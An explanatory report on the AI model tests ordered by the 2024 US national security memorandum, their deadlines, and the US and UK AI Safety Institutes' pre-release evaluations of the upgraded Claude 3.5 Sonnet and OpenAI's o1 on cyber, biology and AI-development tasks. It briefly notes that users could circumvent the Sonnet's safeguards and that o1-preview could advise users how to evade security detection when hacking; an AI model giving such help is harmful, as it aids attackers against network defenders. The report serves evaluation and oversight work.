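# The AI model tests ordered by the 2024 US National Security Memorandum: what was done and what was not

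## What the memorandum ordered and when it was due

On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a directive on how the US government should develop, use and test artificial intelligence for national security. Section 3.3 gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines for testing AI models, such as finding out whether a model could help its user mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The most prominent task went to the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, which had 180 days to pursue tests of at least two advanced models before their developers released them to the public. Biden left office on 20 January 2025, before the first testing deadline. The memorandum stayed in force under President Donald Trump until 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)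 replaced it.

### The memorandum and the order behind it

A national security memorandum is a presidential directive that sets policy for the executive branch. Each administration picks its own name for these directives, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Presidential Directives* (2019). Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump issues National Security Presidential Memoranda. Such a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, according to the privacy group EPIC in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI*. It remains in force after the President who signed it leaves office, until a successor amends or revokes it.

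Presidents need not publish national security directives in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and for decades most were highly classified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump Broadcasts His National Security Directives*. Biden published the main text of NSM-25, so outsiders can compare what agencies had to do with the public evidence of what they did.

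The memorandum grew out of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which set AI policy across the whole government. Section 4.1 of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming (structured attempts to find a system's flaws). It also required the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act to require companies developing potential "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, security measures and the results of their own red-teaming. Until Commerce set a different threshold, this requirement applied to any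 model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

Section 4.8 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), called for a separate memorandum on national security. The President's National Security Advisor and the deputy chief of staff for policy had 270 days to oversee a draft. The draft had to guide the military and intelligence agencies in adopting AI and address adversaries' use of AI. The memorandum added government tests of commercial models before release, which section 4.8 does not mention. Section 3.3 of the memorandum links these tests to the safety provisions elsewhere in section 4 of the order.

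MeriTalk reported in July 2024 that the National Security Council had delivered the draft in line with the 270-day limit, which expired on 26 July. Biden signed the memorandum ninety days after that date. The deadlines ran from the signature, so if he had signed on 26 July with the same time limits, the first testing deadlines would have fallen in November 2024, while he was still in office.

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced US AISI in the same week as the executive order, on 1 November according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. It placed the institute within NIST to carry out the duties that the order had given to Commerce. The institute was to develop standards for testing AI models, evaluate the most advanced ones and cooperate with similar institutes abroad, including Britain's. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary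 Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

The memorandum raised the standing of this young office. A senior administration official called it a "formal charter" for the institute, as quoted in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. On 3 June 2025, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained inside NIST and kept its role as industry's main government contact for testing, according to slides from NIST (2025). The same office was therefore responsible for any of its tasks due after the name change.

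### Which agency tested for which risk

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing work by type of risk and by secrecy. Section 3.3(c) made US AISI the main point of contact for AI developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests before release. Its remit covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", a model's capacity to act without human direction. The one explicit exception was nuclear risk, which the memorandum assigned to the Department of Energy.

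Section 3.3(f) covered testing that draws on classified information. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of government systems, had to test whether models could be used in offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy had to test them for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons. The memorandum therefore assigned unclassified cyber testing to US AISI and classified cyber testing to NSA.

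No single agency was responsible for classified testing for chemical and biological risk. Section 3.3(g) assigned the testing to "the United States Government" as a whole. It also assigned a joint plan to three agencies, a pilot project to the Department of Energy, and technical advice to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

Every agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI systems also had to share the results with US AISI within 30 days of finishing, subject to the rules on classified information. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, US AISI was to pass that finding to the developer. Under section 3.3(d), agencies remained free to test models they were thinking of buying, and an agency that wanted to use a model for national security was responsible for judging whether it was suitable. Neither task was part of US AISI's role. A Pentagon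 trial of a chatbot for its own staff would not count towards the tasks in section 3.3(e).

The memorandum uses two terms for the models it covers. A "frontier AI model" is a general-purpose system near the best performance of its time, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments, so a model at the frontier one year can be well behind it the next. A "dual-use foundation model", a term from Executive Order 14110, is a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. The task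 of testing two models applied to frontier models, and the guidance for developers covered dual-use foundation models.

### The due dates

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI* counts 30 directives with explicit deadlines in the memorandum. Thirteen of them are in section 3.3(e) to (g). The memorandum sets each deadline as a number of days from its signing on 24 October 2024, so the 180-day tasks were due on 22 April 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird gives the same date in *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*.

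The table uses the memorandum's own verb for each task, because some verbs impose stronger obligations than others. Three entries, on publishing practices, biosecurity tools and computer-based research, belong to the same set of tasks but concern the wider control of biological and chemical risk more than model testing.

| Due date | Days | Agency | Task | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | 120 | NSA, through its AI Security Center | "shall develop" the capability for rapid classified testing of models for offensive cyber threats | 3.3(f)(ii) |
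| 21 February 2025 | 120 | Department of Energy, mainly through NNSA | "shall seek to develop" the capability for rapid testing of models for nuclear and radiological risks | 3.3(f)(iii) |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | US AISI | "shall pursue" voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier models before release | 3.3(e)(i) |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | US AISI | "shall issue" guidance for developers on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models | 3.3(e)(ii) |
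| 22 April 2025 | 180 | US AISI | "shall develop or recommend" benchmarks or other methods for assessing general capabilities | 3.3(e)(iii) |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | Department of Energy | shall "complete initial evaluations" of a frontier model for nuclear and radiological risk | 3.3(f)(iii)(A) |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | National Science Foundation, with others | "shall seek to convene" researchers and publishers on safe publication of biological and chemical models | 3.3(g)(iv) |
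| 22 May 2025 | 210 | Department of Energy, DHS and US AISI | "shall coordinate to develop" a roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations | 3.3(g)(i)(A) |
| 21 June 2025 | 240 | Departments of Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security; National Science Foundation; others | "shall, as appropriate, support efforts" to use computing and AI for biosafety and biosecurity | 3.3(g)(ii) |
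| 21 July 2025 | 270 | US AISI | "shall submit" a first annual report to the President on safety assessments of frontier models | 3.3(e)(v) |
| 21 July 2025 | 270 | Department of Energy | "shall submit" a first annual assessment of its nuclear and radiological evaluations | 3.3(f)(iii)(B) |
| 21 July 2025 | 270 | Department of Energy | "shall establish" a pilot project able to run classified chemical and biological tests | 3.3(g)(i)(C) |
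| 17 April 2026 | 540 | White House science office, National Security Council staff and pandemic office | "shall develop" guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer | 3.3(g)(v) |

Inauguration day, 20 January 2025, came 88 days after the memorandum. The first testing deadlines were 32 days away, and the deadline for the two-model task was three months away. Only two deadlines in the public text came before the handover, one for a working group on buying AI and the other for a coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers.

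Any testing work that agencies finished under Biden was therefore early, and his administration missed none of these deadlines because work unfinished on 20 January was not yet due. The dates alone do not show that the next administration abandoned the work. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) said it remained to be seen whether Trump would rescind, replace or keep the memorandum. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his new term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, but left the memorandum in force. All thirteen deadlines passed while it was in force, the last of them seven weeks before it was replaced.

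### How firmly each task bound the agency

"Shall issue", "shall submit" and "shall establish" are the most demanding forms, because each requires a finished product. US AISI, for example, had to issue guidance for developers by 22 April 2025. The guidance had to cover how to measure capabilities relevant to biological, chemical and cyber threats, how to address societal risks such as impersonation, how to prevent misuse, how to test whether safeguards work, and how to manage risk from before development through to release.

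The benchmark task is looser, since US AISI could "develop or recommend" a method. It could have met the requirement by referring developers to a suitable test built by someone else.

NSA and the Department of Energy both had 120 days to build similar capabilities, but under the memorandum NSA "shall develop" its own, while Energy "shall seek to develop" one. On a plain reading, NSA had to produce a working capability, while Energy had to make a serious attempt. The memorandum contains no explanation for the difference, although Energy's assignment was more elaborate. That assignment included automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, facilities cleared for secret nuclear weapons data, and the technical and legal means to move companies' models into those facilities.

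Sixty days later, Energy had to use this capability to "complete" initial evaluations of a frontier model, although its duty to develop the capability was less firm. The evaluations also had to be finished within 30 days after NNSA received the model at a suitable level of classification. To have the full 30 days and still meet the April deadline, NNSA would have needed a model by 23 March 2025.

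The two-model task is softer still. "Shall pursue" describes a course of action, and the sentence adds that the task is "subject to private sector cooperation". US AISI had no power under section 3.3 to demand an unreleased model, so it depended on developers to grant access. If it had asked several companies and all had refused, it would have complied without testing anything. The condition would not have excused a failure to ask. Nor does it soften the rest of the paragraph. Once a test took place, the White House text required it to assess whether the model could:

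- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously
- automate the building and deployment of other models with those abilities

US AISI also had to give the developer and the National Security Advisor feedback on the risks it found and on any mitigations before release. The memorandum calls the testing "preliminary" but does not specify how deep it must go or set a minimum number of challenges or hours.

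The meaning of "coordinate" depends on where the memorandum uses it. In the part on building data centers, CSIS took the word as a tacit admission that Congress and the states held much of the authority. Section 3.3(g) uses it in a more ordinary sense, to say that three agencies had to produce one roadmap together. That leaves it unclear which of them would be responsible for a delay.

Under section 8, agencies had to carry out the memorandum only as far as the law and their funding allowed. The memorandum also created no right that anyone could enforce in court, so outsiders could not sue under it over a missed deadline. The only built-in check was an internal reporting requirement in section 6. Commerce, Energy, Defense and several other bodies each had to give the President a detailed account of their work on every task, also by 21 July 2025.

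### What counts as done

NSM-25 also has a classified annex that, according to section 1, covers further sensitive issues, "including countering adversary use of AI". The annex could contain more testing tasks with earlier deadlines, which outsiders cannot check. The statement that no testing deadline fell before 20 January 2025 therefore applies only to the published text.

Researchers had already met a version of this problem with Executive Order 14110. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), checked the order's requirements against public evidence. It marked a requirement "implemented" only if there was sufficient evidence beyond the White House's own fact sheet. "In progress" covered partial, ambiguous or continuing work, and "not verifiably implemented" covered claims that the researchers could not confirm. Of 21 early requirements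 that the White House called complete, they could verify 11 as fully implemented and 8 as in progress. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that they could confirm 49 of 69 at the 180-day mark. These gaps remained even though the White House was publicizing the order's progress, so a lack of public evidence that a requirement was met should not be taken as proof that it was not.

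Three similar labels work for the testing tasks. A task is "done" if a public document or a statement by a responsible official shows that the agency delivered what the task's verb required. Accepting an official's word is more lenient than the Stanford method, but better evidence will seldom be available for classified work. A task is "partly done" if the evidence shows a real portion of the product, such as guidance on some of the required topics. A task has "no public result" if no document or official statement shows completion, though the agency may still have done the work in private. Saying that an agency did not do the work requires positive evidence, such as an official's admission or an auditor's finding. Lateness is separate and depends on the dates in the table.

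For some tasks, the lack of a public record is stronger evidence that the work was not done. Guidance for AI developers is useless unless developers can read it, so if nobody can find it, it probably does not exist. But the memorandum did not require anyone to publish a report sent to the President through the National Security Advisor, or to disclose NSA's classified capability, so either could exist without a public record. Stanford HAI noted that even a list of agencies that had not finished a risk assessment could be sensitive, since it might show an adversary where the government was unprepared.

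## The joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 29 August 2024, eight weeks before Biden signed the memorandum, US AISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give US AISI access to its major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the institute on research into measuring and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements as not legally binding, so access was voluntary, as it would be under the memorandum's two-model task.

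US AISI planned to give the companies feedback together with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The two institutes had been partners since April 2024. In June 2024, UK AISI tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with US AISI, as MeriTalk reported. Once it had its own agreement, US AISI could test the next version itself.

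The agreements outlasted Biden's presidency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had renegotiated them by May 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them "ongoing".

### From first access to publication

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, two days before the memorandum. It gave the upgrade the same name as the June version (the "older Sonnet" from here on).

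US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests during a limited period of access and helped each other with methods and interpretation. According to their technical report, both teams first tried the model on a "development set" of practice challenges and read the results by hand to find faults in the set-up that might be limiting its performance. They then corrected the prompts and the software environment, ran the full set of tests and reviewed the results.

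The practice runs mattered because a clumsy set-up can produce a low score even for a capable model. Ordinary users learn over time how to get the best out of a model, and the institutes wanted their scores to reflect some of that learning. They also made a few corrections after the full run. UK AISI, for example, repaired a programming tool that kept timing out and accepted some correct answers that the agent had submitted in the wrong format. These corrections were reasonable, but staff made them after seeing results, so the final scores depend partly on how hard they looked for bugs.

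Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. Neither NIST's official summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, nor Anthropic's release post, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), mentions any change to the model as a result. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* lists the joint test alongside a separate assessment by METR, an independent research group.

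The institutes published their results on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. This was the first time they had shared results from testing the same unreleased model in parallel, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

### How the institutes measured the model

Both institutes used the same basic method, and they used it again for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In the simpler tests, the model answered questions with known answers. In the others it worked as an agent, using software tools inside an isolated virtual computer. The agent repeated three steps:

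1. The testing software sent the model a prompt containing the challenge, a description of the tools and a record of the results so far.
2. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action.
3. The testing software turned the proposal into a command, ran it in the virtual computer and added the output to the record for the next prompt.

The loop ended when the agent finished the challenge or ran out of steps. Its tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and file editing. For cybersecurity it also had Ghidra, the NSA's program for analyzing compiled software.

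In the cyber tests, the institutes counted a challenge as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of N attempts, a measure called Pass@N. This suits cases where a user can easily check whether an attempt worked, since an attacker may need only one success. It also produces higher scores than a single attempt would. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts, is a better guide to reliability.

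The institutes reported many of the scores with a standard error, which estimates how much the average might have differed with a different set of similar challenges. They calculated it by dividing the standard deviation of the scores across all the challenges, a measure of their spread, by the square root of the number of challenges. In their later report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) divided by the square root of one less than the number of challenges, which makes almost no difference for a set of 40. They also warned that the error bars leave out the effect of the agent's design, so the true uncertainty is larger.

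For comparison, the institutes gave many of the same challenges to the older Sonnet and to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. If a model already on the market can do as much, a new release gives attackers little that they do not already have. But the institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnets. This made them less likely to miss a real advance by the upgraded Sonnet, but it may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. They also gave every model the same number of attempts and messages, without adjusting for the cost of running each one.

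The table shows the institutes' headline scores. The last column gives the upgraded Sonnet's scores from December, when the institutes tested it again to compare it with o1. US AISI presented its biology results as charts, so the table leaves them out.

| Test | Size | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | Upgraded Sonnet in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber, at least one success in ten attempts | 40 challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 35% |
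| UK cyber, non-expert level, same measure | 29 challenges | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| UK cyber, apprentice level, same measure | 14 challenges | 36% | 29% | 46% |
| US AI development, average improvement | 9 challenges | 57% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering, average success rate | 6 families of challenges | 66% | 64% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning, average success rate | 6 families of challenges | 47% | 35% | – |

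### Biology

US AISI tested the model's biology skills with LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Models already matched experts on many textbook-style tests, so a slightly higher score on one would have revealed little. US AISI used 1,166 questions from five of LAB-Bench's eight categories: DNA and protein sequences, molecular cloning, laboratory protocols, figures from research papers, and tables from research papers.

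PhD-level experts had also answered questions for the LAB-Bench paper. They could skip questions, whereas US AISI made the models answer every one. To make the comparison fairer, US AISI credited the experts with the expected score of a random guess on each question they had skipped.

The experts had been able to use software for the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter with bioinformatics packages. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences with these tools, but much worse without them. The tools had no clear effect on cloning, a category with only 33 questions. The model roughly matched the experts on tables but did much worse than them on cloning, protocols and figures.

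The sequence result suggests that tests without software tools can understate what a model can do in practice. Many earlier biology evaluations gave models no such tools, although real users often have them. If US AISI had also tested without them, it would have ranked the model below human experts.

The questions covered only practical research. US AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons, and it acknowledged that multiple-choice scores cannot show whether a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory. It suggested trials in which people attempt real laboratory work with a model's help. UK AISI also assessed the model's biological capabilities but did not publish its findings.

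### Cybersecurity

US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. The fastest human team took two minutes to solve the easiest challenge and almost 25 hours to solve the hardest. The upgraded Sonnet solved ten of the 12 challenges that a human team had solved within 20 minutes. It solved only three of the other 28, and none that had taken humans more than 75 minutes.

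That made 13 of 40, or 32.5%. The older Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14, or 35%, so the upgrade looks like a small step backwards. The standard error is much larger than the gap, though. For 13 successes in 40 it is:

√(0.325 × 0.675) ÷ √40 ≈ 0.468 ÷ 6.32 ≈ 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points

For 14 successes, the standard error is 7.5 percentage points. One standard error either side of each score gives a range of 25.1% to 39.9% for the upgraded Sonnet and 27.5% to 42.5% for the two reference models. These ranges overlap so much that the 2.5-point gap is no evidence that either reference model was better.

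All the models faced the same challenges. The older Sonnet and o1-preview both solved all 13 that the upgraded Sonnet solved, and each solved one more in only one of ten attempts. That one success accounts for each model's entire lead over the upgraded Sonnet. On Pass@1, the upgraded Sonnet scored higher than both, with 26.5% against 25.8% for o1-preview and 25.3% for the older Sonnet. When US AISI repeated the test in December, the upgraded Sonnet also moved ahead of the older one on the main measure, with 35% against 32.5%.

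UK AISI used 47 similar challenges, 15 of them from a public competition. Experts inside and outside the institute wrote the other 32, which UK AISI kept private to reduce the risk that they would be in a model's training data. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly worse on the private challenges, which could mean that some of the public ones were in its training data, but UK AISI had too few challenges to tell.

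Expert reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it required. Most were at the level of a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, or a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. None reached the levels that UK AISI reserves for nation states.

NIST's summary quoted only the apprentice-level result, in which the upgraded Sonnet solved 36% of the challenges and the older Sonnet 29%. There were 14 challenges at that level, so the upgraded Sonnet solved five and the older one four, and the standard error is about 13 points. In December the upgraded Sonnet solved six of a set of 13 challenges (46%). There were more challenges at the non-expert level, where the upgraded Sonnet solved 90%, the older Sonnet 82% and GPT-4o 52%. The scores support a clear lead over GPT-4o, but not over the older Sonnet.

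The model's weakness on harder challenges is better established. It failed all four network challenges above non-expert level. It also failed all eight challenges that required at least apprentice-level skill in planning and carrying out a multi-step attack. However, UK AISI had not designed its tests to cover that skill fully and drew no strong conclusion about it.

UK AISI also had experts step in on three challenges that the agent had failed, to find out how much help it needed. On the first, the model consistently found two of the three weaknesses but made no progress on exploiting the last, even with hints. On the second, it could not write a working attack even after experts supplied the right strategy and part of the code. On the third, it produced a correct plan but could not carry it out. These trials are more informative than a failed automatic run because the experts could rule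 out simple misunderstandings, though three challenges are a small sample.

### Software and AI development

US AISI also tested whether the model could improve other AI models. A model that cannot carry out a cyberattack might still help someone build one that can. US AISI used nine of the 13 challenges in MLAgentBench, a public benchmark, and left out the four that lacked usable starter code. One of the nine was to train a program to identify wildlife in undersea photographs.

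Each challenge has its own measure of success, such as accuracy or speed, so US AISI converted the results to a common scale:

score = (agent's result − baseline result) ÷ (best human result − baseline result)

The baseline was usually the performance of the starter code. An agent that made no improvement scored 0%, and one that matched the best human entry scored 100%. US AISI limited scores to that range and averaged five attempts per challenge.

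The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% across the nine challenges. The published average for the best reference model, the older Sonnet, is 48%, but this appears to be an error, because its results on the nine challenges average 46%. Using 46%, the gap is 11 points, about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference, and US AISI did not consider it statistically significant. The upgraded Sonnet had the best average on six of the nine challenges, but it scored 10% on the one that involved speeding up a language model, compared with 47% for the older Sonnet.

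The December results are stronger evidence of a real improvement. US AISI allowed more attempts and more messages, and it reported results for eight of the challenges. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 49% and the older Sonnet 30%, a gap of about two standard errors. OpenAI's o1-preview also averaged 49%. US AISI had not included o1-preview in the first round of this test, so the "best reference model" in that round was the better of only two models. The upgraded Sonnet was probably better than its predecessor but no better than what OpenAI already sold.

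UK AISI ran a broader set of challenges in 14 families, each made up of variants on one type of problem. The challenges took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. UK AISI averaged the success rates of the families in each area, so a family with 20 attempts counted as much as one with 1,000.

In software engineering, the upgraded Sonnet scored 66% and the older Sonnet 64%, which is close to a tie. The upgraded Sonnet did better on three of the six families and worse on the other three. In machine learning, it scored 5%, while the older Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored 0%.

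The gap was wider in general reasoning, which included finding information in documents and interpreting data. The upgraded Sonnet scored 47%, against 35% for GPT-4o and 29% for the older Sonnet. About two-thirds of its 12-point lead over GPT-4o came from one family of tasks, in which the agent had to work out how profitable various activities were. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 87% of those attempts and GPT-4o in 37%. UK AISI also disclosed that it had not run some challenges the intended number of times, and that it may have recorded some technical faults as failures by the agent.

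### Safeguards and stated limits

Both institutes found that users could circumvent the model's safeguards against harmful requests, as earlier research had found for other public AI systems.

The institutes tested a pre-release version of the model in a narrow set of areas and called their findings preliminary. They did not judge whether the model was safe to release, and they warned readers in a disclaimer not to take the results as an indication that any system is "safe or appropriate for release". They also noted that the size and likelihood of a risk depend on many factors beyond a model's capabilities.

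Several of the limits the institutes listed suggest that the scores understated the model's abilities. They spent far less on each challenge than it would have cost to hire a person for the same work. UK AISI tried only one agent design in its cyber tests, and both institutes expected users to find better techniques after the release. A failed challenge is therefore weak evidence that the model could never solve it. The institutes planned longer tests of released models to get firmer answers.

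The scores are also weak evidence of what later models can do. In 2026, UK AISI reported that the length of cyber challenges leading models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

The decision to release the upgraded Sonnet was Anthropic's. The company ran its own tests for catastrophic risk and concluded in its release post that the model still belonged under ASL-2, one of the AI Safety Levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the model card addendum, Anthropic applied the same level to the model's new ability to operate a computer, explaining that it had found no indicators of catastrophic risk.

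## The joint test of OpenAI's o1

The second joint test covered o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. OpenAI had trained the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and had offered an early version, o1-preview, since September. US AISI and UK AISI gave OpenAI their findings before the release and published them on 18 December. Their summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, concluded that o1 performed about as well as models already on the market, except that it could solve some cryptography challenges that those models could not.

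The institutes used the same method as for the upgraded Sonnet, but tested only biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. They did not explain why they dropped the safeguard tests. However, the version they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, so trying to circumvent its safeguards would have revealed little about the released model.

Other agencies also helped US AISI. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, read transcripts of the models' attempts at the cyber challenges. They gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were, and on what each model's strengths and limits might mean for real attacks. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and DHS helped with the biology tests. The institutes did not publish the specialists'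 opinions, so outsiders cannot tell how much those opinions influenced the conclusions.

| Test | Measure | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber, 40 challenges | Solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% (upgraded Sonnet, o1-preview) |
| UK cyber, non-expert level | Same | 79% | 90% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| UK cyber, apprentice level | Same | 36% | 46% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| US AI development | Average improvement | 48% | 49% (upgraded Sonnet, o1-preview) |
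| UK software engineering | Average success rate | 50% | 67% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| UK general reasoning | Average success rate | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |

### Faults in the version tested

The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. An agent with these problems can work out the right next step but fail to take it because the testing software cannot turn its text into a command.

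Staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so they went back to the practice challenges, made further repairs and ran the whole set again. The published scores come from the repaired set-up. The institutes warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions.

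The released model was probably better in this respect. OpenAI (2024) added a note to its o1 system card on 19 December saying that it had improved the model's ability to follow formats and instructions after a "near-final" version. It is unclear which internal version the institutes had.

The same system card describes a similar problem at METR, the research group that had also assessed the upgraded Sonnet. METR tested an earlier version of o1 and estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. With a simple agent, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the agent, partly by having it choose among six options at each step, and o1 roughly matched people who had two hours for each problem. It also did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude was still using the simple agent.

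OpenAI released another improved version to developers on 17 December, the day before the institutes published. OpenAI's *o1 and new tools for developers* reported that this version did much better than GPT-4o at function calling, in which a model sends structured requests to other software. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that o1-preview had not supported function calling for developers. The institutes' scores therefore probably understate what customers could do with o1, but these sources do not show by how much.

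### Cybersecurity

US AISI reused the 40 Cybench challenges with the same limits, and again counted a challenge as solved after one success in ten attempts. By that rule o1 solved 18 challenges, while the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14. The standard errors are 8.0 percentage points for o1 and 7.6 for the other two. If the models had faced separate sets of challenges, the standard error of the gap would be:

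√(8.0² + 7.6²) ≈ 11.0 percentage points

A gap of 10 points would then be unremarkable. But all the models faced the same challenges, and much of the uncertainty in each score comes from the choice of challenges, which affects every model. A paired comparison removes that shared part by looking only at the challenges on which two models differed. Since o1 solved everything that any reference model solved, it beat the upgraded Sonnet on four challenges, lost on none and tied on the other 36. The average difference is 0.10, and its standard error is:

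√(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ √39 ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

The gap is now about two standard errors instead of less than one. But the standard error formula is unreliable with only four differences, and an exact calculation gives weaker evidence. If the two models were equally good and each difference were a coin toss, all four would favor o1 one time in 16, and all four would favor the same model one time in eight. The paired comparison is stronger evidence of a real advantage than the separate error bars are, but it does not establish one.

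The o1 model solved three challenges that none of the four reference models solved, all involving cryptography. On one of them, Permuted, o1 succeeded in all ten attempts and the reference models failed in all 40 of theirs, a difference that luck does not plausibly explain. Of the other two challenges, o1 succeeded three times on one and once on the other.

The o1 model also solved one web challenge only once in ten attempts, while one of the reference models solved it six times. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so in a repeat of the test o1 could easily have failed a challenge that a reference model solved. The evidence for a new skill in some kinds of cryptography is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general lead in hacking. Even in cryptography the skill was limited, since no model solved any of nine other challenges in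 that category. Across all categories, o1 solved nothing that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes, and the upgraded Sonnet had the same limit.

In UK AISI's tests, by contrast, o1 trailed the upgraded Sonnet at both of the main skill levels. The technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in one place and 36% in another, but the official summary, updated in February 2025, uses 36%. The upgraded Sonnet solved six of the 13 challenges at this level. A score of 36% falls between four solved (31%) and five (38%), so o1 trailed by only one or two challenges.

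UK AISI judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best reference models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It found no challenge in these areas that only o1 could solve. The upgraded Sonnet solved one that o1 did not, a harder challenge rated for a practitioner with three to ten years of experience. UK AISI also reported that o1-preview could warn users when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise them how to avoid detection. It expected that o1 could do the same.

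OpenAI's own tests did not show a general advance either. OpenAI gave o1 12 attempts at each of more than a hundred capture-the-flag challenges. The model solved 13% of the professional-level challenges, compared with 16% for o1-preview, and 13% of the college-level challenges, compared with 25% for o1-preview. OpenAI attributed most of the difference to o1-preview's better instruction-following, and rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low.

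As in the first joint test, UK AISI ran out of time to look for the upper limit of the model's abilities. It found that o1 failed every challenge requiring apprentice-level skill or above in planning and carrying out an attack. By 2026, UK AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations.

### Biology

US AISI reused the five categories of LAB-Bench questions. It found o1 generally comparable to the best reference models. o1 did as well as human experts on tables but worse on cloning, protocols, figures and sequences. Access to bioinformatics software brought its sequence score close to the experts' level but made only a marginal difference on cloning.

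Two additions made these results more informative than the first round's. US AISI had o1 answer each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and took its most frequent answer. With the software available, o1 matched the experts this way. Single-answer scores may therefore understate the help a user can get by asking the same question repeatedly.

The other addition tested whether the multiple-choice format inflates a model's score, since a model can rule out wrong options without knowing the right one. US AISI rewrote five groups of sequence questions, 40 in each, so that the models had to supply the answer. Scores generally fell for o1 and the reference models. The exception was a group that asked how many fragments an enzyme would cut a piece of DNA into, probably because a list of options helps little with such questions.

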